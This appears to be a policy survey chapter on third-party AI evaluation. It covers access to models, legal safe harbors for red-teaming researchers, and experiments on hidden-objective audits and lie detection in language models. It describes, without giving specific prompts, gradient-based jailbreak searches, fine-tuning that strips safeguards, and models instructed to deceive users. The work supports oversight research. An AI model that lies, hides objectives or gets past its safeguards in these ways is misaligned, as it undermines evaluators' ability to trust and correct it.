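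A shortage of evaluators also limits testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing the most advanced models for safety. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but METR has between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20. If every developer asked for the most thorough kind of audit now, evaluators could not meet the demand. Some models go untested because no evaluator has time for them.

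It is hard to say how much favoritism there is, because developers and evaluators negotiate each contract separately and keep the terms confidential. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues say such agreements should settle access, security, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Outsiders usually cannot check whether existing contracts do so. They also cannot see which evaluators asked for access and were refused, or whether a developer gave an evaluator little time because of a launch date or because the evaluator's earlier report was harsh. If a developer blocks publication of a finding, the public may never learn that the finding exists.

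Where no published source existed, Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they know some of these contracts firsthand, but their employers would also benefit from deeper access. Their evidence is enough to show that access is discretionary and usually shallow, but not how often developers reward or punish evaluators for their findings. The SEC, by contrast, had surveys in which company staff admitted to selective disclosure.

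### AEF-1, a minimum standard written by evaluators

In December 2025 eight organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. They were METR, SecureBio, Transluce, the research institute RAND, the auditing nonprofit AVERI, Princeton's HAL project, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. AEF-1, the Forum's first standard, sets out what it calls minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Adan and colleagues summarize them as follows:

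- **Access:** the evaluator can at least put any question it likes to the model, and ideally can also examine the model's internals.
- **Resources:** it has enough computing power to explore and to repeat its tests.
- **Time:** it has long enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Autonomy:** it decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- **Transparency:** it is open about its methods.

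AEF-1 calls for enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues), so the level of access can differ between evaluations.

A shared standard helps evaluators negotiate. An evaluator who asks for a month can point out that others ask for the same, and Charnock and colleagues expect both sides to spend less time haggling. But no developer has to accept AEF-1, and one that finds it too demanding can look for an evaluator that does not insist on it. The conditions also apply to each evaluation separately, so a developer could meet them all for METR and turn everyone else away. AEF-1 is therefore closer to a voluntary version of a minimum-access duty than to an equal-access rule.

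The Forum's founders are all based in the United States or Britain. Adan and colleagues object that most of the organizations that wrote such standards already had the means to meet them, and they compare AEF-1 with the work of evaluators who lack those means.

### Who ran the models in Africa and in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for AI evaluations that concerned Africa and took place between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Using public documents, three researchers then coded each project independently and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

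They recorded two kinds of control. Design authority belongs to whoever decides what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority belongs to whoever controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models. A team that paid for its computing with a foundation grant counted as controlling it, because the funder could not withdraw the money at will. A team that relied on a technology company's free credits had partial control at best.

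Two projects received the highest rating for independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda trained and tested speech recognition models with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, and a group of South African universities used its own computers and paid cloud services to study the sentiment of tweets. Both projects were short of money or labor, but they did not depend on the goodwill of an AI company.

For Uhura, a benchmark by the African research community Masakhane, researchers translated tests of scientific knowledge and truthfulness into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used the companies' commercial APIs and free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. They designed the tests and published the results independently, but Adan and colleagues rated the project's independence as only partial because the companies could have ended the researchers'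 access.

None of the twelve projects documented access to a commercial model before its release, or to the internals of one. They therefore found any problems in a commercial model after the company had decided to sell it.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The cases also show that no team in the sample got beyond partial independence through control of the design alone.

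Adan and colleagues also asked whether this problem was specific to poor countries or common to shared testing. Ten government bodies belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, which published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The researchers coded what each institute did in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States skipped the third.

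| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs, and Canada is a rich country, so national income cannot fully explain the difference. In the multilingual tests, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform, and staff from other institutes rated the answers in their own languages.

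An institute that cannot run the models is less able to correct mistakes in the method. In the July 2025 exercise, the organizers used AI models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. In most risk categories, the disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. France ran its own variations and tried a different prompt for the judge. Kenya's staff reviewed the Kiswahili results by hand, but there is no record that they could run the tests again.

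Developers did not cause this division of labor in at least two of the exercises. The pilot tested Llama 3.1 405B, and the multilingual tests used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, all of which anyone can download. An equal-access rule for developers would therefore have changed nothing in those exercises, because the other institutes lacked a share in running the tests, not access to the models.

The pilot report names only the pilot's three leaders, and reports in general may describe leaders' work more fully than that of other participants. Adan and colleagues cannot tell from the records whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models or were content to specialize.

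### The restricted releases of 2026

Until 2026, an evaluator without an invitation could usually wait for a model's release and test it as a paying customer. That was not possible with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to members of a program called Project Glasswing in April 2026. The company believed the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic picked twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and some 40 other organizations that it did not name.

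The members were to find and fix software weaknesses before the model spread more widely. That is a sensible reason to restrict a dangerous tool, but it meant that Anthropic chose them as users of the model. A software company that searches its own code with Mythos will learn something about the model's abilities, but it has no particular reason to study whether the model deceives its users or to publish what it finds.

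Those without access to Mythos could check Anthropic's claims about it only indirectly. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) describes one attempt. Anthropic had presented a bug that Mythos found in FreeBSD, an operating system, as a discovery at the frontier of AI. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect the same bug. His test casts doubt on that example but could not measure Mythos's other abilities.

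Anthropic's contact with public authorities varied widely. The Next Web reports that Anthropic briefed CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and the Commerce Department before the announcement, and that the National Security Agency got access to the model. Britain was soon running its own tests. The Decoder, citing Politico, reports that most cybersecurity agencies in the European Union had little contact with Anthropic.

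The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under EU law, had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that these meetings covered the model's abilities but did not lead to access. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the Commission tried for weeks to get access but failed. In the same period, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office. The AI Office's competence was the same in both cases, so it does not explain the difference in access, though the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

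Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to The Parliament Magazine that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers and to minimize leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said that UK AISI had a proven record. If he is right, Anthropic had a defensible reason for its choice, but one that favors evaluators who already had access, since UK AISI had built its record on models that developers had let it test. Lawmakers in the European Parliament were angry, and the magazine quotes a demand for access to Mythos "on equal terms".

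In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop supplying certain advanced models to foreign users without a license, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 from the public and halted the rollout of Mythos 5, while some members of Project Glasswing kept access to Mythos Preview. An American evaluator who had planned to test Fable 5 as a customer lost access along with the foreign users the order targeted. A promise by Anthropic to treat all evaluators equally could not have overridden the order.

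OpenAI used a narrower restriction for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It sold the model but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Ordinary customers have a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. An uninvited evaluator can therefore test how well the refusals hold, but cannot directly test what the model could do without them.

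## Legal protection for researchers who test without an invitation, since March 2024

An uninvited researcher can still open an account and test whatever a developer offers to the public. If she studies safety, the developer's rules probably forbid many of her questions, because she wants to know whether the model will write racist abuse, reveal private information or explain how to commit a crime. Her messages look to the developer much like those of a customer who wants these things for himself.

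In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and 22 co-authors asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test models without an invitation and not to close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws partly on the writers' own experience of testing models. "Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws.

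### What a developer can do to an uninvited researcher

Every customer accepts the developer's terms of service, which usually list forbidden uses. In early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited much of the testing that outsiders had used to find weaknesses in their models. A company has grounds to close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms, and possibly to sue her.

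The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, adds to the risk. The owner of a computer can sue anyone who uses it without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized, and many violations are also crimes. A company could argue that it authorized customers to use its model only within its usage policy. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the law to tests of AI models is complicated.

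In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not protect a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside hackers who report flaws. She says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

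Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. The copyright owner can sue, and a willful violation for commercial gain is a crime. Software can be copyrighted too, and researchers feared that a company might describe its model's safeguards as a lock.

Companies can suspend researchers' accounts without going to court. Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, helped show that the image generator Midjourney had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation, and kept his subscription fees. Its terms also warned users whose copyright infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest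 research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld most details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check or count these cases.

Longpre et al. draw their evidence for the wider effect from informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. Many researchers waited to see how a company treated somebody else's work before they began their own. Some chose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Longpre et al. point out that this sample leaves out people who were too worried to do the research. It also consists largely of people who wanted more protection. The conversations make the fear credible, but we can't estimate from them how much research it prevented.

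### The proposal of March 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies. The review found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher suspended by Anthropic, Meta or Cohere could therefore expect no explanation and no appeals process.

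Some of the companies already had legal safe harbors, but these covered traditional security problems, such as a way into another user's account, and did not protect a researcher who got a model to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which let them judge the motives of their own critics. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published on the paper, concluded that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. By then OpenAI had read an early draft of the paper and widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety, but exactly what the new wording covered remained unclear.

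Longpre and colleagues drafted a legal safe harbor that addresses each of the legal threats. The company promises not to bring claims under the DMCA, treats the research as authorized under the CFAA, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit it. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that she acted in good faith. But a company cannot make promises for prosecutors, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to deal with criminal liability through clear guidance or, where necessary, a statute.

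Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It offers a research access program with independent review of proposals, hears appeals against suspensions, and restores accounts that it suspended wrongly. It also promises not to limit research on the grounds that the results may be against the company's interests. This promise goes further than Regulation FD, which leaves a company free to stop meeting an analyst who has criticized it.

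In return, the researcher accepts duties that are already common in security testing:

- She tests only the systems that the company has listed as open to testing.
- She reports a vulnerability promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal.
- She does not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users.
- If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it at once and deletes her copies.

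Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith. In a legal dispute, the researcher would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that she had followed the rules. For account suspensions, they suggested two procedures. In the first, a university, nonprofit or government program approves researchers in advance. The company gives each of these partners its own access key, so it can trace misuse to the partner responsible. Meta had used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. In the second procedure, the company still decides whom to admit, but it publishes its criteria, answers applications by a deadline and lets researchers appeal, ideally to independent reviewers.

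### The Copyright Office's refusal in 2024

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress issues the rule. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included Longpre asked the Office to cover other harmful outputs too. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research.

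The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended against the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives her reasons. She doubted that section 1201 applied to the research at all, and considered three kinds of measure that its supporters had described as locks:

- **Accounts.** A login system is a lock, but most district courts have held that a person who uses valid credentials does not circumvent it, even if she breaks the terms of service.
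- **Limits on the number of requests.** These make users slow down, and they do not control access to a copyrighted work in the sense of the statute.
- **Filters and safety training.** An ordinary user supplies no key to get an answer, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the system processed researchers' prompts differently from anyone else's.

She also found that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem, because the companies run the models on their own servers and can turn a researcher away even if copyright law permits the research. She quoted the safe harbor paper, in which Longpre and colleagues wrote that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions".

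The supporters gave her no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. One study of chatbots' safeguards had left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated tests, but the researchers did not say that fear of the law had influenced them. Southen had finished his project despite his suspensions, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. In both cases the trouble came from the company's control over accounts, which supports the argument for a technical safe harbor much more than for a legal one.

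NTIA supported the exemption and disagreed with the Register on one technique. It thought a researcher who got a model to reveal hidden instructions might be circumventing a lock if the developer had trained the model to keep them secret. It also gave more weight than the Register did to academics who said section 1201 deterred them. NTIA argued that the statute still matters when a contract forbids the same research, because the penalty for breaking the contract may be smaller than the statutory penalty.

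The Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a comment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

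The refusal was better for researchers than it sounds. The Register had worried that an exemption might imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that techniques for researching the trustworthiness of AI did not violate section 1201, and it welcomed the clarification. But the Register relied on a record she called thin, and a court could read the statute differently. Her reasoning also does not affect liability under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

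She suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to return with evidence in the next round. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions for that round until August 24, 2026, and issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. Exemptions from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Shortly after the 2024 decision, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told a workshop that real examples of abandoned research would be very helpful to advocates of legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Such examples are hard to collect because people who drop a project out of fear have little reason to say so publicly.

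### A system for reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at the same workshop that security testers have rules about this, but that when he found flaws in AI models, he wrote a paper and put it online. If other companies have built the flawed model into their products, they need to be told too.

In March 2025 a group of 34 authors, again including Longpre, proposed a common procedure. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe how it would work:

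1. The researcher fills in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns the model's answers, she also states how often the bad answers appear.
2. She sends the report to a new Disclosure Coordination Center.
3. The center forwards it to everyone who may need to act, such as developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies.
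4. For a sensitive flaw, the center sets a period before publication and handles requests to extend it.
5. The public learns of the flaw when the period ends.

The center would be useful because a flaw in one model often appears in similar ones, and at present a researcher may report it to one developer while the others remain unaware. Software companies often take reports through a general email address, but Longpre and Appel want an interface that lets researchers report anonymously and stay in contact while the company fixes the problem. They recommend bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

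Under the 2025 proposal, a company would refrain from legal action if there was no evidence that a researcher had broken its rules for testers, so she would not first have to convince it of her good motives. The center would also take some control over the timing of disclosure away from the company. Companies can now ask for that control in their own policies. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, researchers are to avoid revealing a vulnerability without notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

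CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research tightly. OpenAI selects members of its red teaming network from applicants and assigns their work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year. It has a separate application program for research on safety and misuse, and it invites anyone to report security flaws through its bug bounty. Anthropic defines good-faith research as testing whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, which doesn't fit well with the work of a social scientist who measures how a model treats different groups of people.

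### HackerOne's safe harbor of 2026

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues her. These commitments closely follow the legal safe harbor of 2024. HackerOne's guide for companies, *Safe Harbor*, lists the 2025 flaw-reporting paper among the recommendations on which HackerOne based the promise.

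HackerOne's guide also says that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to common standards and best practice. But the guide names no arbitrator, so a dispute they cannot settle may still end in court. A company also may not withdraw protection retroactively from research that already qualified, though this rule does not cover research that is still planned.

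HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research applies to new customers by default, but companies must choose to switch on its AI safe harbor. A company that adopts the AI safe harbor still decides which of its systems are open to testing, and could leave out its most important model. The promise also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A bank can authorize tests of its customer service chatbot, but if the chatbot runs on another company's model, the bank cannot promise that the model's developer will tolerate those tests.

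HackerOne's announcement does not include a promise to keep accounts open. An exemption from the terms of service removes a common reason for suspending a researcher, but an AI company's automatic filters may still flag her. The legal half of the 2024 proposal has therefore made more progress than the technical half, even though suspensions are the better documented problem. This makes sense for a company, because it gives up little by promising not to bring a lawsuit it was unlikely to bring, while a promise not to suspend accounts affects its daily defenses against misuse.

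### Bad actors who claim to be researchers

Developers' main worry is that criminals would claim protection, for example by saying they asked for malware only to test whether the model would write it. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what a person does, which he must justify afterwards. Someone who uses the malware and never reports a flaw has broken the rules, and the company can still sue him. They add that companies would still have a duty to prevent misuse.

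This works well for lawsuits, because a court always judges conduct after the event. It works less well for suspensions, which a company uses to stop harm in progress. If a stranger asks fifty questions about growing a pathogen, the company cannot wait ninety days to see whether he files a report. The risk also grows as models become more capable, and the proposal dates from the time of GPT-4.

Approval in advance deals with this better, because the company knows who is asking before the questions arrive. But it brings back the gatekeeping that a safe harbor was meant to reduce. A microbiologist at a large university could easily get approval, while an independent artist like Southen might not. Longpre and colleagues saw a related danger, that companies would accept only a few partners or leave out critical organizations. They proposed that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource,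 a US program that shares computing power with researchers, help choose the partners.

Even an independent body would need a way to decide which researchers to approve. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that there were no clear frameworks to show which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. Independent review of suspensions avoids that problem, since reviewers judge work already done. But appeals take time, and a researcher who wins after a month has lost that month and perhaps access to the version of the model she was testing. Developers could require advance approval for the most dangerous subjects and offer quick appeals for everything else. Somebody would also have to pay for the computing. The Register warned in 2024 that heavy testing on companies' servers might affect their ability to offer free or cheap services.

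### Withdrawal, and the limits of a promise

A company can withdraw a voluntary safe harbor for future research or never adopt one, and companies with more to hide have less reason to adopt one. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. Stanford's policy brief called a safe harbor for good-faith research a top priority for policymakers. Governments have since worked on protection for some evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes safeguards for them, and some American bills would give immunity to independent verification organizations, which a public authority licenses to assess AI systems. An artist or a doctoral student working alone would not hold such a license.

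A statute could stop companies from withdrawing the promise, but it would still protect only tests of systems that researchers can already reach. Longpre and colleagues wrote specifically about publicly released models. They called the technical safe harbor a precondition for earlier and deeper access, but did not claim that it would provide either. No safe harbor would have let an uninvited researcher test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because she could not open an account for it. A good one would protect her account while she tested the public version of GPT-6 Astra, but it would not let her test the version with full cyber capabilities or inspect the internals of either version.

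## How much access an evaluation needs: experiments from 2024 to 2026

A researcher who tests the public version of a model under a safe harbor has only black-box access. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether that is enough for a proper evaluation. Legislators need an answer because a minimum-access duty has to specify a level of access, and a level set too low would do little for evaluators.

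In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on testing methods and concluded that evaluators need white-box access. They also wanted evaluators to have "outside-the-box" access, which means documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

### Why outputs alone may not be enough

An evaluator can prove that a model has a flaw by making it fail once, but no number of good answers proves that it has none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an evaluator can tell the model she is a conservative, then that she is a liberal, and compare the replies. If she finds no difference, she may have asked the wrong questions. With access to the model's activations, she can check whether anything inside the model distinguishes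 the two users. If nothing does, she has much stronger evidence that the model cannot tailor its answers this way. Casper and colleagues concede that the tools for this are still imperfect.

Several of their other reasons concern what an outsider cannot tell from a system's answers. A commercial system usually combines a model with filters on its inputs and outputs, so an evaluator who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter. A developer that learns what the test contains can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

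White-box access also makes it easier to search for failures. Evaluators can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search step by step for an input that makes the model misbehave. With black-box access they mostly have to guess. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on freely downloadable models and trying the results on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards.

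These arguments show that some problems are hard or impossible to find from outputs, but not how much an evaluator gains from each further level of access, because Casper and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Some of their evidence on gradients came from image models, and they acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.

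They also warned that a custom of black-box testing could become law. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

### The hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and asked teams with different access to the model, who did not know the objective, to find out what was wrong with it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not.

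The game's advantage is that the researchers knew the right answer, which is rarely true of a commercial model. But one team's failure may partly reflect its members' skill or luck. The successful team had both the training data and the weights, so we cannot tell which of the two made the difference. If the training data revealed the objective, a right to inspect documents might have been enough. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of methods for detecting deception, in which those that used the model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

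### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, think that the debate about access has neglected two other things evaluators need: data, meaning answers collected from the model, and computing power to analyze them. They measured how all three affect the quality of an evaluation. The experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question about a model whose correct answer they already know, and a way to score the evaluator's answer.
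2. They train a probe, a small neural network that plays the part of the evaluator. The probe receives what an evaluator would see and gives a verdict.
3. They repeat this for every combination of access, number of queries and size of probe, which stands for computing power.
4. They score each probe on cases that it did not see in training.

Access increases in a fixed order. At the lowest level, the probe receives only the model's final answer. The next level adds a confidence score or the probabilities of the words in the reply. Later levels add the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation, starting with those nearest the output and working back toward the input. Goyal and colleagues trained each combination 64 times with different random choices, because a single run could have done well by chance.

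**The fairness gap.** The probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for them:

Δ = |average of f(x) for group 1 − average of f(x) for group 0|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and let the probe see between 4 and 100 answers for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of answers. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), more answers reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

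This is expected, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs and an evaluator with enough of them can calculate it. Calculating the gap does not explain why it exists, so the result does not contradict Casper and colleagues, who had pointed out that a system can pass statistical tests of this kind and still reason in a biased way.

**Manipulated answers.** If a regulator asks how a bank's model would treat a certain applicant, the bank could report the model's answer for a different applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small models. For each query, the dishonest developer picked a similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and reported the model's response to that input instead. The probe had to tell these responses from honest ones. It was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more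 suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, the confidence score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The average with all of these was roughly 0.69, which would still mean many mistakes, but it includes probes that saw only one query per model and were close to guessing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

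Goyal and colleagues also tested a cruder deception, in which the developer chose the nearest input with the opposite prediction and ignored confidence. These inputs lay close to the model's boundary between yes and no, where its confidence is near zero. Checking the confidence score alone caught almost all of them. The access an evaluator needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer cheats, which the evaluator cannot know in advance.

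**Lies by language models.** The third task used four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and data from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks the model whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Separate instructions, which the probe does not see, tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gives a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

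The table gives average scores for the largest probe. A transcript is one question with the model's reply. Each column after the first adds to the access in the previous column.

| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | Plus one hidden layer, 100 transcripts | Plus one hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
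| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Across the four models, the first hidden layer added 0.13 on average. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

### Trading data for access

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of access and number of transcripts that give the same quality of evaluation, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. On Gemma, two very different combinations lie close to the curve for a score of about 0.93. An evaluator who has 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities but cannot see inside the model scores 0.932, and an evaluator who has 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scores 0.930. A developer that refused to reveal the hidden layer could make up for it by allowing thirty times as many transcripts.

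For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts do not make up for lacking access to a hidden layer. An evaluator with that many transcripts reaches 0.884 without a hidden layer, compared with 0.983 from 100 transcripts with one. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities are better than 100 with a hidden layer. A regulator that worked out from one model how many extra transcripts make up for lacking a hidden layer could therefore be badly wrong about another model.

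Charnock and colleagues took a stricter view in their January paper, writing that different kinds of access do not seem to substitute for one another. Their example is a backdoor, which is very hard to find from outputs even with the training data. The two views are compatible. More queries can replace deeper access when the outputs contain weak evidence, as they do for the fairness gap. In the manipulation task, the yes-or-no answers contained no evidence of cheating, so more of them did not help.

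The lie detection scores probably understate what an evaluator can do with text alone. The text-only probe receives a compressed count of the word fragments in the reply, without their order, so it cannot check whether the claim is true. In one transcript, Llama says that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine, which a person with an atlas would recognize as false. Goyal and colleagues say that their scores are lower bounds, since a better method might get more out of the same resources. That applies especially to the text-only scores, so the real advantage of hidden layers may be smaller than 0.13.

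### Where more access stopped helping

In lie detection, each hidden layer after the first added 0.01 or less on average, though Mistral kept gaining from deeper layers. In the manipulation task, the middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input still helped, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that they had not met in training. Goyal and colleagues tried three:

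- The model denies knowing the answer to a question about weapons or hacking when the user says he intends harm.
- It chooses a wrong option in a multiple-choice question on the same subjects.
- It describes its own character falsely, for instance as selfish instead of supportive.

With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. Scores on these lies were highest when the probe used word probabilities and fell when it also used hidden layers. Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every access level that included a hidden layer.

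Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned the signs of one kind of lie, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. This is a serious problem for evaluators, who usually do not know what kind of dishonesty they are looking for. It is not a good reason to withhold access, though, because evaluators need access to the hidden layers to find out whether using them helps, and can leave them out if they make a method less accurate.

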